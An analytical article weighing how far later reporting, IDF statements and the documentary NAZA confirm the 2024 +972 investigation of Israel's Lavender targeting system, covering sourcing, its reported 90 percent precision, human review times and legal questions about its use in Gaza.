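# How far later reporting has confirmed the 2024 investigation of Israel's Lavender AI system

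## What the April 2024 report claimed and what would confirm it

Lavender is a computer program that Israel's military uses to sort intelligence about people in Gaza. The public learned its name on April 3, 2024, when the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister publication. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be a militant, and an army that bombed people with high ratings after very little checking. The military immediately rejected most of this and still does. Other newspapers, the military and a documentary film have since added much more information, though less of it bears on the original claims than the amount of coverage would suggest.

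### The military and its systems

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began bombing Gaza after October 7, 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, intercepts communications and built many of the military's AI tools.

Much of what outsiders know about those tools comes from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished in full. The IDF keeps a bank of vetted targets, with locations as precise as a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building. In the first weeks of the war, the air force used up targets faster than analysts could add them. To refill the bank, the IDF turned to the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends targets, chiefly buildings and other military sites. It combines the output of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages,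 satellite images and social networks.

Abraham describes Lavender as a program that estimates how likely a person is to belong to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. In his account, the military fed it information on known members of both groups. The program learned which characteristics those members share, looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on the rest of the population, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target, so the length of the list depended on the threshold they chose.

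In its own account of the two systems, the IDF (2024) instead calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence. It does not mention a score.

### Six officers, six claims

Abraham's main sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked first-hand with AI that generated targets. He also had footage and slides from a 2023 lecture, a book by the commander of Unit 8200, and United Nations casualty figures. The number of officers behind each statement in the article ranges from one to six, so the statements are best assessed separately.

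The best-supported claim from the start was that Lavender exists and scores people. All six officers had worked with systems of this kind, and a serving commander had already described a very similar one in a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University. "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center, said the system finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Abraham does not quote him using the name Lavender.

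Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. This figure is not a count of people killed. One of the four, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that it was the peak and that the number "changed all the time" with the threshold for marking someone. When officers lowered the threshold, the program began to mark police and civil defense workers.

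The claim that about 10 percent of those marked were errors comes from a manual check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence personnel reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. This is a precision of 90 percent, meaning the share of marked people who were correctly marked. Applying the error rate to the whole list gives a shaky estimate of 3,700 people wrongly marked, because the sample reflects the list at one moment. When officers lengthen a list by lowering the threshold for inclusion, it will normally contain a larger share of mistakes. Sampling error is a smaller concern (with 300 names it would be three or four percentage points either way). The error rate also depends on who counts as "affiliated". A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data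 included civil defense workers.

The article's most famous number, 20 seconds of human review per target, comes from B. alone, who was describing his own practice with suspected junior militants. He checked only that the target was a man. Abraham attributes the rule that officers needed to check only the target's sex to more than one source. The rule and the timing therefore need separate confirmation.

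One officer said the army accepted strikes on junior militants that it estimated would kill up to 20 civilians, and another put the limit at 15. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five and then rose again.

Finally, the officers said that the army preferred to strike marked men at home with their families, usually at night, because its surveillance could easily link a person to a house. Several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked these men and alerted an officer when one of them entered his home. A source said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. Abraham also cited UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half, came from 1,340 families. That pattern fits the officers' account, but it cannot show which program, if any, was used in a given strike. In its April 2024 reply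 to the Guardian, the IDF "outright" rejected the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

### Corroboration, repetition, extension, concession

Independent corroboration of a claim is support from people or documents that do not rely on its original sources. If B. was wrong about the 20 seconds, every article that repeats B.'s account of them is wrong too.

Much of the 2024 coverage repeated +972's report without adding independent evidence. The Guardian published its own story about Lavender, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it, as Fortune (2024) noted the next day, so both stories relied on the same witnesses. It is easy to count those accounts twice when a legal commentary, Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), refers to what "the newspapers" allege on the word of "numerous members" of Israeli intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces'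 Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise takes the 10 percent error rate from +972. Such commentary may explain well what would follow if the claims were true, but it gives no further reason to believe them.

"Extension" here means new evidence from the original reporter or publications. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* credits Abraham with some two dozen further investigations, including one on an internal Israeli intelligence database indicating that 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians. +972 and Local Call also obtained a recording of Col. Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the army's computing center. According to Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data*, she told about 100 military and industry people that the army used commercial cloud services and AI tools. Because a recording or a database does not depend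 on an anonymous officer's memory, it can be stronger evidence on its own subject than anything in the April report. But neither the database nor the recording shows how long an analyst looked at a name from Lavender.

The IDF had the most reason to deny Lavender's existence, so its acknowledgment of the system is strong evidence. On April 7, 2024, four days after publication, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender on the record, as UPI (2024) reported. The IDF's page on its data technologies, first posted that June and last updated in October 2026, names both systems and explains how analysts use them. Lavender's existence is therefore no longer in dispute. But the concession is narrow, since the IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with Col. Yoav's lecture, unless he was talking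 about some other program.

### Whose sources did the Washington Post have?

The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation comes closest to a second investigation by another newsroom. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously, and obtained documents. They credit +972 with first reporting Lavender and its scoring. They usually give the number of people behind a finding. Three described Lavender's scores, two described a loosening of the rules for checking its output, one soldier described attacks without any corroboration, and another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. For a figure on acceptable civilian deaths, the Post relied on the New York Times and Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organization that collects soldiers' testimony. The article does not mention the 37,000 figure, the 10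 percent figure or "Where's Daddy?"

Neither article rules out that some of these people are Abraham's officers. His six had used the tools in wartime, and anyone asking about wartime checks would look for sources in the same small group. The former senior leaders who told the Post about the history of Unit 8200 are less likely to be among his six, but their evidence mostly concerns the unit, not what analysts did with a Lavender score in October 2023. The person who mentioned the male-only check gave nearly the same account as B. and may be B.

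If the same officer spoke to both newsrooms, the Post's work makes it unlikely that Abraham misheard, embellished or invented what he reported, but it does not test whether the officer was right. Only a different witness could do that, and readers cannot tell whether the Post had one.

The Post's account differs in some details from the April 2024 report, which is weak evidence that it is independent, since people who merely pass on a published story tend to repeat its numbers. The Post dates Lavender's development to 2020 and says vetting a recommended target took from three minutes to five hours, whereas B. said 20 seconds. Still, the same officer may have spoken to both reporters and told the second things he did not tell the first.

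Some of the agreement between the articles is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because they may share sources. The Post's interviewees said that a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed his phone number or address. Abraham had listed the same three signs eight months earlier, taking them from *The Human-Machine Team*, the book by Unit 8200's commander. Both articles also appear to draw on the same Tel Aviv lecture. The Post's documents might offer independent evidence, but the article does not attribute any finding about Lavender to them.

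The London Review of Books published a smaller check in September 2024. Its writer had spoken to intelligence veterans over several months and reported that her own sources confirmed the wide use of Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?". This is useful evidence about "Where's Daddy?", the tracking tool, which the Post does not mention. But she changed her sources' names, and some of them had left the military a decade earlier and could hardly have seen Lavender in use. She attributes the 20-second figure to what whistleblowers "told reporters", so the article is another repetition of that claim.

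### NAZA and its 24 soldiers

*NAZA* is a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, produced by the Guardian. Its title is the Hebrew military acronym for expected civilian deaths. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on Tel Aviv rooftops over three years, and that they published some of the testimony "almost immediately" in +972, Local Call and the Guardian. They do not say how many soldiers gave the published testimony, or whether the six officers of April 2024 are among the 24. If all six are, at most 18 of the sources are new, and Abraham may have quoted some of those in his later articles.

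The film can add some support by showing that many more than six people tell a similar story, but it cannot serve as an independent check on Abraham's reporting because he helped choose and question the witnesses.

In September 2026, the IDF objected that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities, or even whether they had served. Outsiders can't verify either. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reported that by October 1 the military had a more specific objection, that the interviewees mostly described the early, intelligence stages of a longer process of approving strikes. That objection makes more sense if the interviewees were real intelligence officers than if they were impostors.

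| Date | Outlet | Kind of evidence | Overlap with the April 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The Guardian | Anonymous officers' accounts | The same accounts, from +972 |
| 2024 | +972 and Local Call, via Dawn | Recording of a named colonel | Same publications, new evidence on a different subject |
| September 2024 | London Review of Books | Interviews with veterans under changed names | Different writer; shared sources possible |
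| December 2024 | Washington Post | More than a dozen interviews; documents | Different newsroom; shared sources possible |
| 2025 | +972 Magazine and partners | Internal intelligence database | Same reporter, new document |
| September 2026 | *NAZA*, by Abraham and Szor | Interviews with 24 soldiers | Same reporter; some testimony already in print |

### Why so few people give their names

An officer speaking on the record about Lavender's use in wartime would be stronger confirmation than another dozen anonymous officers. This is unlikely because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, which is why the Post says it withheld its soldier's name. News organizations in Israel must also submit articles on security matters to the military censor, an office within the IDF, before publication. The censor can remove details that readers would need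 to check a story, and its approval of an article does not mean the military endorses the contents.

The risk to sources is real. In October 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called on the attorney general, the military and the Shin Bet security service to identify and prosecute the people in *NAZA*. According to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA*, he wanted charges of both "serious information security offences" and criminal defamation. The first charge suggests that the soldiers gave away something real, while the second suggests that they made things up. Both could be true of different passages in the film, and the prime minister's letter is not evidence for either.

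Under these rules, those who speak by name mostly have permission, as Shoshani does, and those who contradict them stay anonymous. The exceptions tend to be officers whose talks to friendly audiences later reached reporters, such as Dembinsky and an officer identified only as Col. Yoav. Named confirmation would probably be lacking whether the April 2024 claims were true or false, so its absence should count for very little either way.

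## From a Lavender score to an approved target

Before the war, the IDF did not add anyone to its target bank on a program's output alone. People familiar with the bank told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated each proposed target. Similarly, an analyst needed two pieces of "human-derived intelligence" to validate a Lavender prediction. The Post does not define this term, which could mean informants' reports or simply something a human analyst found. Most of the argument about Lavender concerns what happened to these checks in October 2023.

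### What raises a score

The Post's sources said that shared WhatsApp groups, frequent changes of phone or address, and an appearance in Hamas files could all raise a man's score. A membership record is direct evidence about the person it names, although it may be years old. The other signs show only that someone behaves as known militants do, and many other people behave that way too.

Changing phones or addresses became a less reliable sign of militancy once the bombing started. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of Abraham's sources said, and almost everyone in Gaza eventually had to leave home. Unless Unit 8200 adjusted for this, civilians' scores would have risen during the war. RUSI found no indication in 2024 that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

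In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Rehak calls the method positive-unlabeled learning. The developers start with a few confirmed militants and a very large number of people whose status they don't know. The program has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean that 80 in 100 people with that score are militants. To find the actual share, someone has to check people with that score by other means.

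### How the checks shrank

Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the IDF's target center around the clock, and many of the analysts there vetted recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel. A soldier told the Post that the IDF also obtained real-time photos of people in their homes, by a method he would not describe. Facial recognition software compared the photos with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but a match confirmed only that the man in the house was the man in the database. Some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether he was still an active member of Hamas.

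Two people said that the IDF cut the requirement for human-derived intelligence from two pieces to one at the start of the war. The soldier said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all. The person who told the Post about the male-only check thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

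The soldier's story could be one of indiscipline in a single division, but somebody with authority must have set a male-only requirement. Dropping the last independent source also matters more than dropping the second, because it removes the analyst's remaining chance to notice that Lavender has marked the wrong man, and every mistake on the list then goes on to the next stage.

The timing is less clear than either article suggests. Abraham's sources said that the army gave sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. That fits the Post's account if the IDF halved the requirement at once and dropped the rest later. But E., an officer Abraham quotes, said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the permission came just as the strikes it was meant for were ending.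 Another source remembered the tracking systems expanding to "tens of thousands" of names some weeks later, once ground brigades had entered Gaza. Abraham does not resolve this, and the number of people the army bombed after checking only that the target was male could differ greatly between the two versions.

The lawyers' role is also uncertain. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Writing for Opinio Juris about that figure, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott guessed that about ten lawyers were on targeting duty at any one time. Each would then have had roughly 17 minutes per target, a pace at which Elliott thought diligent review implausible. But some of the targets were probably old entries in the target bank that had already passed review, and the announcement doesn't show how many came from Lavender.

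### Three minutes or 20 seconds

The Post's range of three minutes to five hours for vetting a target probably doesn't measure the same step as the 20 seconds that B. gave Abraham. The range covers vetting in general, for the Gospel's recommendations as well as Lavender's. B. was timing only the check of whether a suspected junior militant was male or female. He added that expected civilian deaths still had to be examined after that, so even by his account the whole process from identifying a target to bombing it took longer than 20 seconds.

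Both figures could be right if analysts spent their hours on commanders and tunnels. Another of Abraham's sources defended that division of labor, saying of junior militants that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in them. The figures conflict only if three minutes was the minimum for every person Lavender marked, at every point in the war, which the Post does not claim. Even three minutes would be a short time to decide whether a stranger belongs to an armed group.

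A rough calculation suggests that, despite the length of the list, the army could have spent much more than 20 seconds on each name if it had been willing to wait a few weeks for some of the strikes. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours of work. At three minutes each they take 1,850 hours, or a little over six hours for each of 300 soldiers. A full hour per name would take each soldier about ten 12-hour shifts. The estimate is crude because the same people also had to vet the Gospel's targets, not all 300 were analysts, and the list kept changing.

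### What "90 percent accurate" means

The estimate of 3,700 people wrongly marked holds only if the 90 percent is Lavender's precision, the share of people it marked who were in fact militants. "Ninety percent accurate" could also mean that the program gives the right answer for 90 percent of all the people it scores. In that case, a much larger share of the people it marked could be civilians, because militants are a small minority of the population.

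Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 belong to an armed group, and that a program is right 90 percent of the time for members and non-members alike. It would correctly mark 27,000 members and wrongly mark 97,000 of the other 970,000 people. Despite the program's 90 percent accuracy, only about 22 percent of the people it marked would be members.

Abraham's text rules out this reading, because the army's manual check covered only targets "selected by the AI system". The check could therefore measure precision but cannot show how many militants Lavender missed.

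To reach 90 percent precision in the hypothetical population, the program could wrongly mark only about 3,000 of the 970,000 non-members, or 0.3 percent. If the reported figure is true, the program is therefore a fairly good classifier, but a fragile one, as the last row of the table shows.

| Invented program | Members marked | Non-members marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time for everyone | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
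| Finds 90% of members, wrongly marks 0.3% of non-members | 27,000 | 2,910 | 90% |
| Finds 90% of members, wrongly marks 1% of non-members | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |

A lower threshold would also flag some of the 3,000 members the program had missed, but flagging all of them would raise the 74 percent only to 76. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Abraham gives no separate error rate for those days.

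It is also unclear what the sample check counted as correct. Abraham describes the 90 percent as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere describes the other 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government might count as a success by the looser standard and an error by the stricter one.

The check was also of names, whereas the army bombed houses it found largely through phones. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes between deciding which groups are lawful targets, classifying individuals, and identifying and locating them. Errors can enter at any of these stages. Even if Lavender classified a man correctly, the bomb could hit his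 brother instead, so the share of strikes that hit the intended militant may well have been below 90 percent.

### Who selected the target?

The IDF has consistently said that people decide whom to strike. On September 11, 2026, in its first response to *NAZA*, it said that only people select and approve strikes. On October 1 it said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike", as Ben Kimon reported, and that Lavender is a database that assists analysts, not a list of targets approved for attack. The IDF's page on its data technologies, posted in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorized intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the only basis for targeting him.

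Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, describes Lavender as a data processing system and accepts that a human decides separately whether to strike, but it still sees a loss of meaningful human control. The IDF denies that AI selects targets independently, but B. made a weaker accusation. He said that he approved the targets himself, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

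Whether Lavender is a database also matters less than it seems, since a database can contain scores. The IDF can truthfully say that a table of probabilities is not a list of confirmed militants, even if officers treated a high score as confirmation. But the Post's three sources contradict the IDF's separate claim, from April 2024, that it has no system that tries to predict who is a terrorist.

The IDF and the officers who spoke to reporters disagree about whether the army relaxed its requirement for an analyst's independent examination in October 2023. Abraham's sources said that the army had authorized them to skip the examination, and the Post's sources likewise described a change in what the army required. This testimony doesn't quite fit Elliott's suggestion, in Opinio Juris, that the IDF describes how the tools are meant to work and the officers describe how people really used them.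 The IDF's page refers to regulations "in force", and none of its statements gives the number of sources that an analyst needed that month.

The IDF also says that the interviewees in *NAZA* mostly saw the early, intelligence stages, and that legal advisers and other specialists were involved later. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the Guardian replied that some interviewees had taken part in several stages, including final approval, and that it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* cites Abraham's 2024 article in support of the IDF, because B. said there that bombing remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

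That examination mattered, but it could not reveal a mistaken identity. It estimates how many civilians will die alongside the target (how many the army accepted is a separate dispute), on the assumption that the target is a militant. If he is a civilian, the estimate omits him, and his death brings no military advantage to weigh against the other deaths. A commander could catch the error only by rechecking the identification. Commanders may not have known when to do so because, according to a former senior official who spoke to the Post, intelligence reports treated algorithmic and human findings "as the same".

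Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision-support tools can erode the judgment they are supposed to assist, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. B. defended relying on the machine because he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", a reasonable preference in October 2023. But under the IDF's own rules, the alternative was to have an analyst check the machine's results, not to rely on a grieving soldier.

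### Is the system itself unlawful?

Woodcock and Rehak argue that using software like Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. Their argument starts from the scoring, where any workable threshold will leave some civilians above it. In that sense, the harm is "pre-programmed". The German version of their interview, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), adds a demand that militaries shut such systems down immediately.

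Under the laws of war, an army must treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about his status. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that its target is not civilian. Israel has ratified only some of the relevant treaties, but Wolf considers this duty likely to be customary law as well, which would bind Israel anyway.

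The best reply is that the law does not require an error-free method, and that it judges the whole process leading to an attack. Analysts working without software also mistake civilians for militants. If an analyst treats a high score as a lead and then investigates, using Lavender is no more unlawful than using an informant's tip, and it may reduce mistakes. A former US military lawyer named Cox argued similarly in the comments under Elliott's article, saying that an army could adopt such technology because it cares about the law, and that having a lawyer review every target is good practice but not always possible. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that unnamed officials from the US, Israel's closest ally, had told her that Israel had not broken the laws of armed conflict, although it was "leaning in towards autonomous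 processes".

This reply rebuts the claim that scoring people is unlawful in itself. It is a much weaker defense of the IDF's conduct in October 2023, because it relies on the investigation that the officers say the army dropped. Wolf, who does not assume that the army used Lavender as reported, also argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, including the choice of features. On that view, whoever put civil defense workers into the training data had legal duties before an analyst saw a name. And if 300 soldiers could have spent an hour on each name and finished the list in a few weeks, it is hard to argue that confirming the target was male was the only feasible check.

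### The records that would settle it

The most useful missing number is how often analysts rejected Lavender's recommendations. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets proposed by a machine, according to Opinio Juris, but he gives no rate. As of December 7, 2026, the IDF had not said how often officers overrode its AI tools, i24NEWS reported.

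If one in ten people was marked by mistake, as the sample check found, careful analysts should have rejected about one in ten. An analyst who only listened for a woman's voice would have approved every wrongly marked man. A rejection rate near 10 percent for junior militants in the weeks after the army approved the lists would be strong evidence against B.'s account, while a rate near zero would be very hard to reconcile with independent examination. This rate would have to exclude targets that officers dropped for other reasons, such as too many civilians in the house.

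Even a high rejection rate would not prove that analysts had rejected the right people. The orders in force that October would show whether the army really let analysts skip the second source and later the first. Ben Kimon reported that the IDF says its assessments after strikes have led it to review hundreds of incidents. If those reviews checked who the targets were, they could show how often a man killed as a junior militant turned out not to be one.

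## The dispute over AI inside Unit 8200 and the tools reported later

Officers in Unit 8200 were arguing about how far to trust AI years before the war. Most of what is public about that argument comes from the Washington Post's December 2024 investigation.

### The pool, the book and the reorganization

During Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, intelligence units rarely shared information with soldiers at the front. Afterwards, Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, built a single database for all military intelligence, which soldiers call "the pool". The unit's leaders considered hiring Palantir, an American software company, to help search their data, but decided to build their own tools.

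Yossi Sariel greatly expanded this work, which began before him. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published in August 2025, traces his interest to a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were Palestinian teenagers previously unknown to the security services. An officer who served under Sariel at the time said that his response was to start "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit also developed a system called "noisy message", which rates Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seem. The idea is close to Lavender's, though the system scores messages rather than people.

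In 2019 Sariel spent a sabbatical year at the National Defense University in Washington, where he wrote *The Human-Machine Team*. He proposed target banks holding the names, locations and behavior patterns of thousands of suspects. He predicted that within five years technology could replace 80 percent of the analysts who specialize in foreign languages. In wartime, he wrote, AI would "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets. Aviv Kohavi, then the army's chief of staff, chose Sariel to lead Unit 8200, and he took command in February 2021.

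Sariel championed a reorganization that split the intelligence work among "AI factories", as commanders called them, at a new target center on the Nevatim air base. Analysts could query the factories' output through the Gospel. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

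According to one person, 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technical jobs by October 2023, twice as many as a decade earlier. Three people said the unit had cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining.

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Kohavi said in 2023, shortly after retiring, that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the new system produced 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase. He had promoted the technology, and his two numbers may not count the same thing, but other published figures allow a rough check.

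The new rate of 100 targets a day is plausible. A Unit 8200 commander said in a talk that the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets during an 11-day war against Hamas in May 2021. At 100 a day, the system would have produced 1,100 targets in that time, so the two figures are consistent if the army bombed fewer than half of them.

The old rate of 50 targets a year is harder to believe, because analysts would have needed 72 years to collect the 3,600 targets that the air force said it struck in the first week of the 2023 war. Perhaps Kohavi counted only certain kinds of target, or the air force hit many places that were never in the bank. Alternatively, software may have already produced much of the bank by October 2023. In that case, the Post's contrast between a painstakingly compiled bank and its quick AI refill is too sharp.

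None of these figures can be used to check how many people Lavender marked, reportedly 37,000. Kohavi was counting targets that had entered the target bank, and names on Lavender's list had not yet been added to it.

### What the critics objected to

The first complaint was about the accuracy of Arabic-language systems. Two former senior leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found some of them inaccurate because they missed important slang words and phrases. Two people also described an audit that found a language tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. These may be the same two people describing the same audit. The article doesn't give an error rate, a date or the software's name.

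A named officer has supported the general point. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the leader of an army language-model project, said in a 2024 lecture that existing models could handle formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported the lecture in March 2025. Sayedoff was probably not talking about the software that the unit had audited, but his point is relevant because much of what Unit 8200 collects is phone calls, in which people speak dialect.

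The software also could not tell from context what a word meant. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two uses. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" one person asked. A tool that flags every mention will catch the conversations about bombs, but analysts will have to find them among ordinary conversations about fruit. This story appears to date from before Sariel's command, so later software may have done better.

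A more serious objection was that, although analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. One former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew. This could have weakened the old rule that a target needed two independent sources. If an algorithm flagged a man because of an intercepted call, and an analyst then cited the same call, a reader could easily count one piece of evidence twice. The Post gives no example of this happening, but the mistake would be hard to catch in a report that did not show where its findings came from.

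The loss of Arabic specialists made all of these problems worse, because they were best able to notice a mistranslation. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, a summary of the Post's investigation, reports that after October 7 the unit recruited more Arabic-speaking analysts, some of them to evaluate and criticize AI systems. This detail is missing from the NZ Herald's text. The recruitment looks like an admission that the unit had cut too many Arabic specialists.

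### Did reliance on AI help cause the surprise of October 7?

Two unnamed former senior commanders told the Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason why Hamas surprised Israel. Junior analysts had once been able to bypass their bosses and warn senior commanders, and the two believed that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning". They cited an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Ben Caspit, an Israeli columnist who has interviewed every living commander of the unit for a book, also blamed overconfidence in technology.

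The example is weaker than it first appears, because a human analyst did find the plans and the failure lay in what her superiors did with them. Commanders were also ignoring warnings long before AI could have distracted them. Showing that the reorganization mattered would require reason to think that a few years earlier she would have got her meeting, and that it would have changed someone's mind. The commanders' testimony is some evidence that she would have got the meeting, but the article contains none that it would have changed anyone's mind. The Shin Bet, which Sariel did not command, also failed to foresee the attack.

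Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024 and took responsibility for intelligence failures, but that was not a concession about AI. On this evidence, overreliance on technology is only a plausible contributing cause of the failure to foresee the attack. Even if it was a major cause, a unit that failed to foresee an attack could still be good at identifying individual militants, which is a different task.

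The IDF told the Post that claims that its AI endangered lives were "off the mark", and that the tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate, but it gave no figures. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argued that the faster Israel can find and remove enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. The war was then in its fourteenth month. It might have lasted longer without AI, but Misztal's argument needs evidence that speed shortened it.

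Misztal learned about the system's safeguards at an IDF briefing in 2021, more than two years before the army reportedly relaxed its rules for corroborating Lavender's predictions. Misztal also recalled that the military "really did believe" its sensors gave it a very good picture of Gaza, and the critics blame a similar confidence for what went wrong.

The buried rocket is a better argument for the IDF, because an analyst can see the fabric in the photograph and check the site again the next day. But a photograph cannot show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so the Gospel's successes with tunnels and launchers are weak evidence of Lavender's accuracy with people.

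### An officer's account of Lavender in the Associated Press

In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation of the American technology behind Israel's war. Its reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of technology companies, most of them anonymously, and reviewed internal company data. The investigation is mainly about commercial software, but it adds more about Lavender than the other 2025 reports do.

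An intelligence officer who had used the systems said that Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The ranking draws on intercepted phone calls and family ties, such as whether a person's father is a known militant who served time. This is further evidence against the IDF's April 2024 statement that it has no system for predicting who is a terrorist. The officer could be someone who had already spoken to Abraham or to the Post. But he did not list the WhatsApp groups and changed phone numbers that both mention, so he was probably not just repeating what he had read. Scoring family ties is also troubling, because a militant's son who never joined anything would start with a higher ranking than his neighbor.

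The report does not say how many people Lavender marked, how often it was wrong or how long analysts spent on each name. It does describe two errors in the wider system:

- The Arabic word for the grip on a rocket launcher's tube is also the word for "payment". Software mistranslated it, and the person checking the translation initially missed the mistake, which could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists.
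- A spreadsheet titled "finals" listed at least 1,000 students taking exams in one area of Gaza. It was attached to several people's profiles as the only incriminating evidence against them, and the system treated the students as potential militants.

An intelligence officer said he caught both mistakes, the first only because he happened to be there. Neither case shows that anyone died, and he did not say that the system involved was Lavender. The IDF replied that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. Someone did review the translation in the first case, but the mistake was still nearly missed.

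The most quoted finding was that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology reached a peak in March 2024 of nearly 200 times its level before the October 7 attack. That multiple doesn't show how heavy the use was, because the earlier level may have been close to zero. One of the officers Abraham cited said the army did most of its bombing of junior militants in the first weeks of the war, months before the peak. The company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools but did not identify the OpenAI models. The Associated Press warns that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription and translation model, can produce text that nobody said, although it does not establish that the IDF used Whisper. But an Israeli officer said he could cross-check material on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, with the military's own targeting systems.

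The investigation also describes a November 2023 Israeli strike in southern Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother in a car. An intelligence officer thought that AI had probably pinpointed a residence earlier in the process. The IDF denied that AI played a part in the airstrike itself, but would not say whether it had helped select the target. The case has no known connection to Lavender, but the IDF's statements about Gaza also leave unclear what role AI played before the decision to strike, which is the point in dispute there.

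In April 2025 Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer of the New York Times described several tools that Israel had tried during the war. One analyzed the phone calls of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, to estimate where he was. An airstrike killed him on October 31, 2023, along with more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. Other tools recognized partly hidden faces and analyzed Arabic text. Their article mentions Lavender only briefly, as an imperfect predictor that Israel used early in the war to help choose targets. This supports the 2024 investigation's claim that the army used Lavender, but not its claims about how little human checking the system's output received.

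### A language model trained on intercepted conversations

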